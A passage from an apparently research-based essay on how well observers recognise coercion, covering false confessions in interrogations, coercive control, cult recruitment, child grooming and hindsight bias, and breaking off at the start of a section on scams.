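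Even a full recording can mislead viewers if the camera points only at the suspect. Daniel Lassiter and colleagues filmed mock interrogations from three angles, showing the suspect, the interrogator or both. Viewers who saw only the suspect consistently judged the interrogation less coercive than viewers who saw only the interrogator. In later studies, the angle also affected trial judges.

All of these viewers judged the same events, so at least some must have misjudged the pressure. The experiments do not establish which camera angle gives the most accurate impression, but people gave more weight to the circumstances when the interrogator was also visible. In their 2025 review, Kassin and colleagues therefore recommend recording every interview from start to finish, with the camera focused equally on both people.

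Pressure can also make suspects behave in ways that observers misread. Kassin and colleagues found in 2003 that mock interrogators who presumed guilt asked more incriminating questions and pushed harder for a confession, which made suspects sound defensive. People who later listened to the tapes could hear the aggressive questions, but they still took the defensiveness as a sign of guilt, even in innocent suspects.

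### Why false confessions are convincing

False confessions can be long and detailed, even though an innocent person does not know what happened. Sara Appleby, Lisa Hasel and Kassin examined 20 known false confessions in 2013. All described sights and sounds from the crime, 80% recounted what the victim had supposedly said, and 40% included remorse or an apology. Korey Wise, one of the Central Park teenagers, said in his false confession that it had been his first rape and would be his last. A detailed confession led mock jurors to convict more often and more confidently than a bare admission of guilt did.

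Garrett found that 62 of 66 false confessions contained accurate details that had never been public. Suspects could have learned some of these from witnesses or rumours, but the police revealed others through leading questions, photographs or visits to the scene. James Trainum, a retired detective, found that he had done this himself when he watched the recording of one of his cases years later. He had been so sure of a woman's guilt that he showed her evidence without realising it, and she put it into her confession. An observer who saw only the confession would have taken her knowledge as proof of guilt.

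A confession may also influence other evidence, which then seems to confirm it. In one experiment, participants were in the same room as a woman at the time of an alleged theft, so they could vouch for her. 95% continued to support her alibi when told she had denied the theft, but only 45% did when told she had confessed. In another experiment, five fingerprint experts looked again at prints they had already judged. Information about a confession or an arrest led them to change 17% of the judgements they had previously got right.

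These are correlated errors, which several people make on the same case because of a shared cause. A juror who hears from a detective, an expert and an unsure alibi witness may count three separate reasons to convict, even though all three depend on one false confession.

### The interrogation trainers' reply

Buckley (2023), writing for John E. Reid and Associates, the firm that teaches the Reid technique, argues in *The Truth About the Research Social Psychologists Use* that these experiments reveal little about real investigations. Buckley says the students and prisoners had little reason to care whether anyone believed them, no trained investigator questioned them, and the observers had no chance to learn how each person normally behaved. Buckley adds that investigators also weigh a suspect's behaviour against the rest of the evidence, which the experiments left out.

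The last objection is strong, since checking a story against known facts is more reliable than studying a face. But it doesn't explain why the investigators in the prison study felt so sure without any case evidence. The evidence on high stakes is mixed. In one study, police could tell truths from lies in recordings of real police interviews. In another, police did no better than chance with televised appeals by people who had killed the relatives they were asking the public to help find.

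Buckley also cites a 2014 experiment by Levine and colleagues in which interviewers who actively questioned people detected deception with 97.8% accuracy. This suggests that the 54% figure, which applies to people who watch or listen, is not a fixed limit on human ability. Someone who can ask for details and check them has a better chance. However, the experiment tested whether interviewers could catch liars, so it does not show that an onlooker can tell when an interviewer is pressing an innocent person too hard.

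Buckley says that investigators in the well-known false-confession cases lied about evidence but also made threats or promises, denied suspects their rights or questioned them for excessively long periods. He says his firm teaches investigators to minimise the moral seriousness of a crime or its psychological consequences, but never its legal consequences. Real cases often combine several tactics, which makes it hard to blame any one of them. But the computer-crash experiment varied the false evidence independently of other tactics. Readers also expected lighter sentences when the detective offered moral excuses, even when they did not think the detective had promised anything.

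Buckley's figures from the field are weaker evidence. In one survey, 112 investigators reported 3,162 confessions over two years, of which courts had suppressed 18. The suppressions measure how often judges found a legal fault, and American courts usually admit confessions that police obtained by deception. Another study of 182 interrogations reported no false confessions, but if trained observers can't recognise one from watching, such a count will miss some. The true rate of false confessions is unknown, so nobody can say how often investigators are wrong to trust a confession in real cases.

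### What jurors believe now

Potential jurors now seem more willing to accept that innocent people confess. Palo Alto University's *When innocent confess* summarises a 2018 survey of 825 students and other members of the public in the United States. Respondents thought that confronting suspects with false evidence was more likely to produce false confessions than true ones. Those who knew of a disputed case, such as the Central Park case, were more sceptical of confessions, although sceptical people may take more interest in such cases. Most still treated a confession as a fairly strong sign of guilt, and they thought other people were more likely than they were to confess falsely.

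A smaller study, *People often don't understand the psychology of confessions* (Reynolds, 2020), found less understanding. Of 151 laypeople, 84% agreed that torture can make innocent people confess, but only 56% thought that lies about evidence can, compared with 94% of experts. Most of the laypeople also believed that trained people can detect lies from brief facial expressions.

Better general knowledge may not change verdicts, since Kassin and Sukel's jurors had already recognised the coercion. In 2025, Kassin and colleagues still listed the belief that innocent people never confess among the reasons judges and juries find confessions so persuasive. They described early results on expert testimony as favourable but called for more research.

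Jurors may also overlook the length of an interrogation, one of the easiest warning signs to check, if they believe that long interrogations are normal. Respondents to the 2018 survey thought that interrogations generally take more than eight hours and need to take that long to get a confession, whereas investigators put the average at about an hour and a half.

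## Do friends, the public and police recognise coercive control?

Coercive control means dominating a partner or relative through continuing isolation, surveillance, humiliation or threats. Unlike an interrogation, which police can record from beginning to end in one room, it can go on for years, mostly at home. A friend or police officer sees a few moments of it and has to work out whether those moments belong to a pattern.

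### Why the pattern is hard to see

Researchers in Northern Ireland wrote stories about two fictional couples to find out whether the public recognises coercive control. ARK, a social policy research hub, published both in *Coercive Control Scenarios A and B (Group 1)*. In the subtler story, Rob and Jane have been together for a year. Rob comes to Jane's workplace for lunch every day, picks her clothes, plans her exercise and orders her meals. He dislikes her talking to other men and usually insists she cancel plans that don't include him. A colleague who saw only the lunches might think he was devoted to her. Wilcock (2025), in *It's just men taking an interest*, argues that ideas about how men and women normally behave help disguise this kind of control.

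Other acts happen out of sight. In the more blatant story, John locks Angela in the house when he goes to work and cuts off her calls home after five minutes. Her parents would know the calls were short, but perhaps not why. Her friends would know that she had stopped seeing them, but the couple's move 35 miles away could explain that.

Some threats are recognisable only to someone who knows what came before. John has told Angela that he will kill her and then himself if she leaves. After that, he can frighten her just by asking where she has been, while a dinner guest would hear an ordinary question. As long as she obeys, he doesn't need to repeat the threat, which makes the control even harder to see. The experiments on assigned essays and phone searches suggest that the guest may well mistake her obedience for agreement.

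Coercive control often occurs without physical violence, which would be easier to recognise. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Experiences of coercive control among Australian women* covers 1,023 women who had recently experienced coercive control, of whom 54% also reported physical abuse. The behaviours the women overall reported most often were jealousy and suspicion of friends, constant insults, monitoring of their movements and financial abuse.

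Observers can't always rely on the target to tell them, either. Brennan, Myhill and colleagues (2021) point out in *Policing a new domestic abuse crime* that abuse can come to seem so normal to victims that they are unsure whether anyone is committing a crime. When a friend asks whether everything is all right, Jane may sincerely say yes, as Mrs Philipp did to Barclays.

### Recognising control in a written story

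Lagdon, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Public Understanding of Coercive Control in Northern Ireland*, had 1,292 adults read both stories in late 2020. A randomly chosen half read versions in which a man controlled a woman, and the other half read the same stories with the roles reversed. Everyone then said how far they agreed with ten statements about each couple. The percentages below combine "agree" and "strongly agree" and come from a shorter report, *Public Understanding of Coercive Control* (Lagdon, Jordan and colleagues, 2021).

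| | Blatant, female victim | Blatant, male victim | Subtle, female victim | Subtle, male victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The behaviour is domestic abuse | 98% | 97% | 87% | 69% |
| The victim would feel frightened | 98% | 96% | 78% | 50% |
| Physical harm is likely in future | 96% | 93% | 57% | 29% |
| The victim should go to the police | 95% | 91% | 44% | 22% |
| The police would see it as criminal | 86% | 80% | 32% | 16% |

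Almost everyone recognised the blatant story as abuse. Most people recognised the subtle one too, especially when the victim was a woman, but far fewer thought the victim was in danger or should call the police.

They weren't necessarily wrong about that. The subtle story contains no threats, and the couple is fictional, so nobody can check whether Rob later became violent. Coercive control was also not yet an offence in Northern Ireland, so people who doubted that the police would see a crime may have been right.

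The 87% also includes many people who were not fully certain. In ARK's detailed results for the subtle story with a female victim, only 51% strongly agreed that Rob's behaviour was domestic abuse (58% of women and 41% of men).

A bigger problem is that both stories described abuse, so there is no false alarm rate to compare with these figures. The survey also asked directly whether Rob's behaviour was domestic abuse, while a friend of Jane's would have to think of abuse unprompted.

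Lagdon and colleagues suggest that people who do not know the term "coercive control" are unlikely to recognise it beyond its obvious forms. In their survey, 63% of adults said they knew what the term meant. In a separate survey of 2,069 sixteen-year-olds, *Young People's Understanding of Coercive Control in Northern Ireland* (Lagdon, Klencakova and colleagues, 2023), only 16% did. Yet when the teenagers read a story about blatant abuse with a female victim, they rated their agreement that it was domestic abuse at an average of 4.36 out of 5. People evidently don't need the term to recognise open threats as abuse. Knowing it might still help them recognise subtle control, but the teenagers did not read a subtle story.

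*Public awareness in Australia about coercive control* (Del Pizzo, Watson and colleagues, 2025), led by Murdoch University, repeated the adult study in Australia. Participants again agreed more strongly with the statements when the control was obvious. They also had more trouble recognising subtle control when the victim was a man. Awareness of the term was low among 152 participants (42%). Murdoch University's *Coercive control still under the radar according to new research* presents that percentage as a figure for Australians in general, but the sample was about 360 people, mostly from Western Australia.

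### Does the victim's gender matter?

When the Northern Ireland researchers changed the victim's gender, they changed the perpetrator's too, so they could not tell which change had affected people's answers. *Attitudes of U.S. Adults towards Coercive Control* (Jordan, Hurst and colleagues, 2025) separated the two by adding same-sex couples. It randomly assigned 1,872 American adults to read about a woman controlled by a man, a man controlled by a woman, two women or two men. Each participant read one story about blatant control and one about subtle control, and those assigned a same-sex couple also read about tactics specific to LGBTQ+ relationships.

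When the control was subtle, participants were most likely to expect fear and physical harm if a man was controlling a woman. They were also more in favour of reporting the behaviour and making it a crime when the victim was a woman. According to *People view coercive control in relationships as less harmful* (Dolan, 2026), the victim's gender mattered more than the perpetrator's, and participants were least concerned when a woman subtly controlled a man. Whether the couple was gay or straight made no significant difference.

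In Northern Ireland, 87% of respondents called the subtle behaviour abuse when the victim was a woman and 69% when the victim was a man, although the two groups read about the same acts. Some people must therefore have judged the behaviour partly by who was doing it to whom. It may be reasonable to expect more physical danger when the victim is a woman, because women are at greater risk of abuse, but that does not justify calling an act abusive only when a man does it.

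### Condemning control when someone else has named it

People readily condemn control when someone describes it as control. *Public attitudes towards coercive control* (Strange, Bartels and colleagues, 2023) reports an August 2022 survey of 3,510 Australian adults for the Australian National University. Respondents judged whether behaviours such as restricting someone's finances or monitoring where a person goes were a crime, wrong but not a crime, something that just happens, or acceptable. At least 95% called each behaviour a crime or wrong, although only 55% said they knew what "coercive control" meant.

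This shows that Australians disapprove of control, but not that they would notice it. The phrase "restricting someone's finances" already describes the behaviour as restrictive, which an observer would have to work out for themselves. A friend is more likely to hear that the partner looks after the money because he's better with it.

Observers may find economic abuse especially easy to dismiss. In *Economic Abuse, Compared to Emotional Abuse and Physical Abuse, Is Minimized More* (Wang, Yamawaki and colleagues, 2025), 160 people each read about either economic, emotional or physical abuse. Those who read about economic abuse played it down more, blamed the victim more and offered less legal advice than the other two groups.

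Strange and colleagues also gave each person a story about a controlling partner, date or parent. Before people answered questions about the story, the researchers told them what coercive control was. In the story about a long-standing couple, close to nine in ten agreed that it was wrong for one partner to try to control whom the other saw. But about seven in ten thought the couple should have counselling to improve their relationship, and more than a quarter said the victim was lucky to have a partner who provided for them. People can evidently recognise a controlling act and still see the couple as unhappy, or even the controlling partner as generous.

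Identifying the signs of coercive control seems harder than condemning them. *Understanding of coercive control increases in community*, by state politician Jodie Harrison, reports that 21% of people in New South Wales could correctly identify key behaviours before a public campaign and 33% could afterwards. Even the higher figure is far below the 95% who disapproved of the behaviours on the Australian National University's list, though the two surveys are not directly comparable.

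### What a friend would see

Angela's story covers five years in three paragraphs. The researchers included only relevant details, put them in order, and told readers what happens when the couple is alone. In real life, a neighbour might hear a plate smash, a friend might notice that Angela no longer replies, and her parents might wonder why she needs permission to buy a train ticket. These people may never tell each other what they noticed, and each would come across their clue among hundreds of unremarkable events.

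A British study put participants closer to a real observer's position. Widanaralalage, Raman and Murphy (2025), in *The effect of victims and perpetrators’ sex on intervening*, asked 381 people to imagine a colleague, called Sarah or Simon depending on the version, who had been in a relationship for ten months. At first they learned only what someone at work might notice: the colleague had become withdrawn, skipped work events, rarely answered messages and no longer talked about family.

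Later in the same story, Sarah explained that her partner tracked her phone, held her bank card, chose her clothes and kept her from seeing her family. She also said she felt lucky to have someone who looked after her. Participants' median rating for whether this was abuse was 5 out of 5, but they rated the relationship only after hearing Sarah's account. The researchers did not ask for a judgement earlier, when her withdrawal alone could equally have suggested depression, illness or a new baby.

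For these reasons, the studies probably overstate how often people recognise subtle control in real life. Friends do have some advantages over readers, because they know what the person used to be like, can see fear in their face and can ask questions. A sister might understand at once why it matters that Jane has thrown out her favourite coat. But she has to be in touch with Jane to notice, and controlling partners often cut off friends and relatives. None of these studies tested the friends or relatives of a real victim while the abuse was going on.

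### Police and the single incident

Police usually arrive because something has just happened. Suppose neighbours call them to John and Angela's house three times in a year, about a smashed phone, a broken plate and a shouting match. Three officers might each write an accurate report of a minor dispute. To see the pattern, one of them would have to read the earlier reports and ask why Angela has no money, no job and no key to the front door.

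Researchers call this approach the violent incident model because police and prosecutors treat each act as a separate crime. Brennan and colleagues cite studies in which officers failed to consider the wider context of incidents and gave too much weight to physical injury. They add that abusive men also tend to describe their behaviour as separate outbursts that someone provoked. An officer who asks only about tonight's argument therefore makes it easier for John to give a misleading account.

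The law once encouraged this approach. Before controlling or coercive behaviour became an offence in England and Wales in December 2015, police had to record domestic abuse under other crimes, such as assault with injury (Office for National Statistics, 2019), and an officer who recognised the whole pattern had no single offence that covered it.

Police seldom recorded the new offence. In 2018/19, the 34 forces that supplied data to Brennan and colleagues classed 2.3% of domestic abuse crimes (13,809 of 605,947) as controlling or coercive behaviour. Yet when Myhill and Hohl examined officers' risk assessments in one English force, coercive control was the main kind of abuse that victims had described. These findings suggest that police often record a single incident after hearing about a pattern of abuse. However, the two studies measured different things, and an officer may recognise control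 but record an assault because it is easier to prove.

### Training whole police forces

In 2014, the police inspectorate for England and Wales reported that officers lacked the skills to deal with victims of domestic abuse. The College of Policing, the officers' professional body, then developed a programme called Domestic Abuse Matters with the charity SafeLives. Its main part is a day of classroom training for at least 75% of a force's first responders. They learn how abusers control victims and manipulate police, why victims may behave in unexpected ways, and how to collect evidence of control.

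Brennan and colleagues tested whether the training led to more arrests for coercive control. They used monthly figures from 33 forces between January 2016 and September 2019. Fourteen of the forces had the training at some point and 19 did not. They compared the change in arrests in trained forces with the change over the same months in forces that had the training later or not at all. Comparing only before and after would have made any training look successful, because arrests for the new offence were roughly doubling every year anyway.

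Training was associated with 41% more arrests (95% confidence interval 24% to 62%), or about 3.3 extra arrests per force per month. The result did not depend on any single force, and the increase was 61% when the researchers compared only forces that eventually had the training.

The effect lasted for about eight months. After that, arrests in trained forces continued to rise, but their lead over other forces shrank. Officers may have forgotten their training or lost interest in an offence that rarely led to a conviction. Arrests had also begun to rise before the training started. That rise was not statistically significant, but it could mean that forces were already changing their policies or that arrests were recovering from an unusually low point.

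### Do more arrests mean better detection?

An arrest for coercive control requires an officer to notice the pattern, believe there is enough evidence and choose this offence over another. Training could have affected any of these steps. For example, an officer who would previously have arrested a man for criminal damage might now arrest him for coercive control without having noticed anything new. Brennan and colleagues did not examine whether arrests for other domestic abuse offences fell at the same time.

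Officers might also have become quicker to suspect control in every relationship, which would be a change in response bias rather than in skill. The arrest figures cannot rule this out, because nobody knows how many of the extra arrests were justified. Some critics of the law feared that abusers would use it to accuse their victims. If John phones the police first and shows them a scratch on his arm, an officer who misreads the relationship could arrest Angela.

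Later decisions by prosecutors and courts do not settle whether an officer judged a case correctly, because a case may be dropped for lack of proof. Brennan and Myhill (2021), in *Coercive control*, found that these cases face greater problems with evidence than domestic abuse cases in general and are far less likely to lead to a prosecution. Lagdon and colleagues cite a government review that found recorded offences rose from 4,246 in 2016/17 to 24,856 in 2019/20, while charging declined. The cases that reached court mostly involved other offences as well, such as violence, so a specific incident still seems to help the prosecution even when the charge concerns a pattern of behaviour.

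The large rise in recorded offences probably reflects greater awareness, since coercive control is unlikely to have become almost six times as common in three years. But people can know about an offence without being able to recognise it. Brennan and colleagues suggest that future studies examine the quality of officers' risk assessments and reports. To measure detection itself, researchers could show officers the same body-camera footage before and after training, including footage of calls to couples who argue but in which neither partner controls the other.

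## Can relatives and outsiders recognise cult recruitment or grooming before harm is done?

A high-control group, often called a cult, governs much of its members' daily life, contacts and beliefs, much as a controlling partner can. When an adult son or daughter joins one, the parents have to work out whether their child was manipulated or freely chose a life the parents dislike. Researchers have argued about this for half a century, partly because no later event settles the question. Child sexual grooming, in which an adult prepares a child for abuse, is easier to study because a conviction can establish what the adult was doing.

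### What relatives see of recruitment

Much of the research concerns the Unification Church, a religious movement founded by the Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon, whose followers outsiders called Moonies. The sociologist Eileen Barker became curious about it in the 1970s after meeting a young member named Matthew. In *Stepping out of the ivory tower* (2011), she recalls that he had a good history degree from Cambridge, yet worked long hours handing out tracts and selling flowers on the street, and was prepared to marry someone he had never met. Anyone who knew him could see that his life had changed, but could not see how the change had happened.

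Former members and researchers describe recruitment as a gradual process that usually begins with warmth. At this stage a mother may hear only that her daughter has made new friends and seems happier. She may also know the recruiter. In a questionnaire for an Australian state inquiry, 38% of the 317 respondents said they had become involved in their group through a friend or family member (Parliament of Victoria, *Impact of high-control groups revealed*, 2025).

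Recruiters may also leave out what the group is or what membership involves. The psychiatrist Marc Galanter concluded that deception had brought in about half of the Unification Church's new American members in the early 1970s. If a son says only that he is going away for "a weekend with some interesting people", his father has no name to look up, and the son may not know any more than his father does.

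The recruit's commitment then grows. A weekend workshop may lead to a three-week one, and later the recruit may quit a job or a degree. Relatives can see these changes, but people who join a convent or an army also give up a great deal, so these changes alone don't show that someone is being manipulated.

Reduced contact with outsiders is probably the clearest sign, but it tends to come late, and relatives may contribute to it. A son who expects an argument whenever he phones home will phone less often. Barker met parents and children who could no longer talk to each other, and found that someone who understood both sides could often get them talking again.

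Even an observer in the room might conclude that nothing is wrong if they are watching only for something dramatic. In *Brainwashing and the Moonies*, the anthropologist Galanti (1984) describes attending a three-day church workshop in California under an assumed identity. She had expected to see brainwashing and did not, but she found that the members influenced her through subtle and powerful social techniques.

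The general public was much less well informed. Barker found fewer than 150 Unification Church members in Britain when many people believed there were tens of thousands. Students in Helsinki told her that there were no members in Finland, although she had drunk coffee with five members half an hour earlier.

*Religious Movements* (Barker, 1986) describes a January 1979 survey in which Albert Gollin asked residents of Washington, DC, about a list of movements, one of which was invented. One in ten claimed to have heard of the invented movement, and more than a quarter viewed it unfavourably. Some may have disliked any group listed with the Moonies, but a relative who reacts to the label "cult" in the same way will raise many false alarms.

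### Did the group manipulate them?

The argument that cults use coercive persuasion, popularly called brainwashing, draws on the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton's work. His 1961 book on "thought reform" in Communist China described how a group can change people's beliefs by controlling what they hear, making them confess their faults and giving them a new vocabulary. Many of the people he interviewed had been prisoners, whereas most cult recruits were physically free to leave.

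The psychologist Margaret Singer argued that a group could achieve similar control without a prison. In her account, the group changes recruits in small steps without telling them where the steps lead, so each decision feels like their own. If Singer was right, a recruit's sincere statement that "nobody is forcing me" is weak evidence that they are acting freely, just as Mrs Philipp's certainty about her payments was.

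Barker tested the idea that such techniques are overwhelming. For the research that became her 1984 book *The Making of a Moonie*, she followed more than 1,000 people who had agreed to attend a residential workshop in the London area in 1979. About 90% did not join the church, and most of those who did left of their own accord within two years. Galanter had found similar results among 104 potential converts in the United States. Barker concluded that people could resist the church's techniques and that the effects were reversible.

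These figures are strong evidence against the popular picture of brainwashing, but they don't rule out manipulation. A fraudster who phones 1,000 people and convinces 100 has still manipulated those 100. A guest who joins because recruiters hid important facts is making a decision based on false information. On the other hand, someone who stays in a strict religious group for life may have understood it from the start and found it worthwhile. So we can't tell from the numbers joining and leaving whether any particular member was manipulated.

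Accounts from members and former members don't settle the question either. Barker points out that supporters of the brainwashing theory relied mainly on former members, especially those whom "deprogrammers" had pressed into giving up their faith. These people condemned their old groups considerably more than people who had left on their own. The deprogrammers may have taught them to see their past as brainwashing, or families may have called in deprogrammers for the worst cases. People's accounts of joining and leaving also become more selective over time.

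Current members have reasons to describe their group favourably. Barker tried to reduce this problem by interviewing a random sample, usually for eight hours or more, and by living in the church's centres. She also insisted on independent funding. Opponents of cults still called her an apologist, and she had attended conferences that the church sponsored. Her figures cover only one movement, so they can't establish how other groups recruit.

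### The psychologists' verdict

In the 1980s the American Psychological Association set up a task force under Singer to study deceptive and indirect methods of persuasion and control. The board responsible for the task force refused to accept its report, writing in the association's *Memorandum* (1987) that it lacked "the scientific rigor and evenhanded critical approach" that the association required.

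The board enclosed two outside reviews. Benjamin Beit-Hallahmi, a psychologist at the University of Haifa, wrote that "brainwashing" was not a recognised theoretical concept and explained nothing. He thought psychologists knew little about techniques of persuasion and should admit it. Jeffrey Fisher of the University of Connecticut objected that the task force had drawn strong conclusions from flawed research and anecdotes. For example, it had no data to support its claim that a significant percentage of cult members were clearly harmed.

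The board members also wrote that they did not have enough information to take a position on the issue itself. Some scholars later overlooked that sentence. Amitrani and Di Marzio (2000), in *"Mind Control" in New Religious Movements and the American Psychological Association*, quote several statements by Massimo Introvigne, an Italian critic of the brainwashing theory, in which he says the association had declared such theories unscientific. They reply that the association had rejected a report, not the theory.

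The association had added to the confusion in February 1987, before the board rejected the report, by signing a legal brief in a case against the Unification Church. The brief stated that scientists did not accept the theory of coercive persuasion as applied to new religions. The association soon withdrew it. Introvigne argued that it did so because of procedure, not substance, but Amitrani and Di Marzio replied that the association never adopted the brief as its final view either.

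The board's answer was little help to parents. They could not infer from the lack of good evidence for the theory that a particular group was honest, or from the horror stories that it was dangerous.

In July 2026, the committee behind the Australian questionnaire published its final report, with 98 findings and a separate volume of people's experiences (Parliament of Victoria, *Inquiry into the recruitment methods and impacts of cults*, 2026). The committee concluded that high-control groups are harder to identify than many people assume, according to Inside State Government's *Victorian Parliamentary committee calls for action on coercive high-control groups*. In the opinion article *Anti-Cultism Down Under*, Doherty (2026) called the inquiry's conclusions biased and unsubstantiated.

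### Families who acted on their judgement

From the early 1970s some parents paid deprogrammers to kidnap their adult children and hold them until they renounced their faith. These parents had often watched their child give up a career and drift away, and, as Barker explains, people they asked for advice told them that the group's techniques were almost impossible to resist or reverse. If that had been true, waiting for the child to leave would have been pointless.

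The deaths at Jonestown also made waiting seem dangerous. In November 1978 more than 900 followers of Jim Jones, the leader of the People's Temple, died at their settlement in Guyana, most of them after drinking cyanide. Nearly 300 of the dead were under 17. Relatives of some members had already raised the alarm, and the US congressman Leo Ryan had gone to investigate. Gunmen killed him as he tried to leave.

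Those relatives had been right, but anti-cult organisations had largely missed the danger. According to Barker, the People's Temple did not feature in their literature before 1978, but for years afterwards nearly every issue of their magazines mentioned it. In Gollin's survey two months after the deaths, almost a third of respondents were willing to see cult members forced to rejoin their families.

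Belief in brainwashing was also common among people with no relative in a cult. Richardson, in *A critique of brainwashing claims*, cites a survey of 383 people in Nevada in which 78% said they believed in it and 30% thought it was necessary to make someone join a cult. If a daughter says she is unhappy in the group, a parent who believes in brainwashing can conclude that the group is harming her. If she says she is happy, the parent can conclude that the group has brainwashed her, so nothing she says can correct the parent's mistake.

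Such mistakes had serious consequences. Deprogramming could cost tens of thousands of dollars or pounds, and Barker notes allegations of physical violence and, in some cases, rape. In 1987 a court convicted a committee member of FAIR, a British organisation for worried families, of kidnapping and injuring a 32-year-old Scientologist. Many members who went through deprogramming returned to their groups more committed and no longer trusted their parents.

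Most people who joined the church in Barker's study left on their own within two years. Parents who believed that only force could free their child would therefore usually have been wrong, at least about that church. A deprogramming that seemed to work did not prove them right, because the same person might soon have left without it.

Averages would not have reassured a parent who feared another Jonestown. A small chance of catastrophe can justify acting on weak evidence, but it justifies less harmful actions more easily. Phoning every week, or asking someone who knows the group to mediate, does little harm if the parents have misjudged the group, and keeps open a way for their child to come home if they are right. Kidnapping the child is harmful even if the parents are right, and can destroy the relationship if they are wrong.

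### Recognising sexual grooming

Researchers studying child sexual abuse don't need to decide whether the child made a free choice, and they can later learn why an adult was kind to the child. This gives them firmer ground truth, although many cases never come to light.

Winters and Jeglic (2016), in *Stages of Sexual Grooming*, describe four common parts of grooming: choosing a vulnerable child, gaining access, winning trust and getting the child used to touch. A coach might choose a lonely boy, drive him home, buy him presents and progress from pats on the back to wrestling. A generous coach might do much the same, apart from the last steps.

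Offenders may also target parents. In one study of offenders from outside the family, 33% had tried to make themselves welcome in the child's home. A mother who relies on a coach for lifts has reasons to think well of him. Scurich and Dietz, in *Psychological Barriers to the Detection of Child Sexual Abuse*, argue that such a general good impression, known as a halo effect, helps explain why people find it hard to recognise abuse beforehand.

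Winters and Jeglic (2016), in *I Knew It All Along*, tested whether people recognise grooming by giving 526 students in New York a story about John, a teacher who coaches a boy named Robbie at baseball. In the grooming version, John hugs his players, goes with them to the bathroom, always offers Robbie a ride home and has him sit on his lap. In the innocent version, he gives high-fives, has the boys go to the bathroom in pairs and drives Robbie home only when his mother asks. A third group read the grooming version with an extra paragraph saying that a court had convicted John of molesting 20 children, including Robbie.

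Readers rated two statements about John from 0 (definitely not true) to 100 (definitely true). Those who knew about the conviction had to rate the statements as if they did not.

| Average rating | Innocent story | Grooming, outcome unknown | Grooming, outcome known |
|---|---|---|---|
| John is a child molester | 17.0 | 31.0 | 60.6 |
| John will sexually abuse Robbie | 18.9 | 33.5 | 58.3 |

Readers who did not know the outcome were more suspicious of the grooming story than of the innocent one, but only by about half a standard deviation, so the two groups' ratings overlapped heavily. It made little difference whether the story described John as Robbie's uncle.

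The ratings are useful for comparing groups, but not as literal probabilities. A 17% chance that an apparently blameless coach is a child molester would be alarmingly high. The grooming story also has no clear correct rating, because many adults who hug children and drive them home are harmless.

Readers most often objected to physical contact. When John was not a relative and readers did not know the outcome, 38% listed Robbie sitting on John's lap as inappropriate, and 21% listed the trips to the bathroom. Few objected to less obvious behaviour, such as spending a lot of time around children.

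Most of the recognition may have depended on some of the obvious acts. In a later experiment with 393 students, reported in *Stages of Sexual Grooming*, Winters and Jeglic dropped the lap-sitting and the rides home and added gifts for favoured players. They also tested each part of the process in a separate story. Readers' average rating of John as a child molester was 17.3 for the full grooming story and 13.0 for the innocent story. The differences among the six stories were not statistically significant.

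Winters and Jeglic concluded that participants could not recognise grooming. That may be slightly too strong, since only about 60 to 70 people read each story, compared with about 175 in the earlier experiment. Readers rated the chance that John would abuse Robbie at 18.1 in the full grooming story and 7.8 in the innocent one, a small difference that a larger experiment might have confirmed. Even so, many of these readers were students at a university that specialises in criminal justice, and the one page they read contained almost nothing except relevant details.

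Jeglic (2019) advises parents to look for several of these behaviours together, for frequent repetition and for the most serious acts, such as sexual talk or touching. This is sensible because a milder act on its own is usually innocent. But the full grooming story combined several behaviours, and readers still rated it low. A parent may also see only one of the behaviours, while a teacher sees another.

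The first outsider to hear about grooming is sometimes another child. *Why They Speak Up (or Don't)*, a study of adolescents groomed online, found that they often told friends their own age. It also cites research suggesting that young people may not know what grooming is, or may mistake it for a real relationship. A friend may therefore know more than any parent and still see no reason to tell an adult.

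### Why the signs seem obvious afterwards

In a 1975 experiment on hindsight bias, Baruch Fischhoff asked students about an unfamiliar nineteenth-century conflict between the British and the Gurkhas. Those who had read how it ended judged that ending more likely than did those who had not. Knowing an outcome changes how people understand the events before it and makes it hard for them to recover their earlier uncertainty.

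The John and Robbie story gives an estimate of how much of this apparent foresight came from knowing the outcome. Readers who knew about the conviction gave an average rating almost 44 points higher than readers of the innocent story. John's behaviour alone accounted for 14 of those points. The other 30, about two-thirds, appeared only when readers knew how the story ended, even though the researchers had told them to ignore the ending.

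Knowing the outcome also changed what people reported noticing. Both groups read the same description of John's behaviour in the grooming story, but 75% of those who were told the outcome said that some of it seemed inappropriate, compared with 52% of those who weren't.

Other researchers found the same pattern. Scurich, Güney and Dietz (2022), in *Hindsight bias in assessing child sexual abuse*, had 371 adults eligible for jury service rate five interactions between an adult and children. Their ratings of how strongly the behaviour indicated abuse doubled in hindsight, even among people trained to identify abuse. In a separate experiment, 159 people were randomly assigned to know the outcome or not, and those who knew rated the likelihood that the adult was a child molester about twice as high. Spenard and Cash also found higher ratings among people who knew that abuse had occurred.

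These experiments are a reason to be careful with claims that "the signs were there". When police arrested the American football coach Jerry Sandusky in 2011 on 40 counts of sexual abuse, many people asked why nobody had identified him sooner. Sometimes a person did see something serious and failed to act, but a neighbour who now remembers a hug as sinister may have thought nothing of it at the time.

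Victims' memories also need careful interpretation. In *Pay Attention! Pay Attention! Pay Attention!!!*, a study of what survivors of abuse want teachers to know, one participant recalled hitting everyone at boarding school because "no one heard my cries". This is good evidence that the child was in distress and that adults should have helped, but weaker evidence that a teacher could have inferred sexual abuse, since children also hit each other because of bullying, grief or violence at home.

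According to *Identification of Red Flag Child Sexual Grooming Behaviors* (2023), 99% of adults who reported childhood sexual abuse in one study recalled at least one grooming behaviour, and they recalled an average of 15 from a list of 42. To judge how strongly such behaviour suggests grooming, a parent also needs to know how often harmless adults do the same things.

Families of cult members face the same difficulty. Parents will remember a child's first odd weekend away with a group as a warning if the child went on to spend ten miserable years in it, but may forget a similar weekend if the child never went back.

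When a family sues a school or club for failing to prevent abuse, the court has to judge in hindsight whether the grooming could have been recognised. Giroux, Coburn and colleagues, in *Hindsight bias and law*, note that legal decision-makers should consider only what was known at the time, but often already know that the case ended badly when they review it. An email in which a parent complained about a coach before anyone accused him of abuse is therefore much better evidence that the parent noticed something at the time than the parent's memory after the trial.

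## Can bank staff, shop workers and relatives recognise a scam in progress?

A scam usually gives observers a set moment to act, because the target has to pay, whereas parents who worry about a cult or a coach have no such moment. If a cashier or shop assistant has to help with the payment, they can question the target before the money has gone. Experienced fraudsters expect this and prepare the target for it.

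### How fraudsters keep other people out

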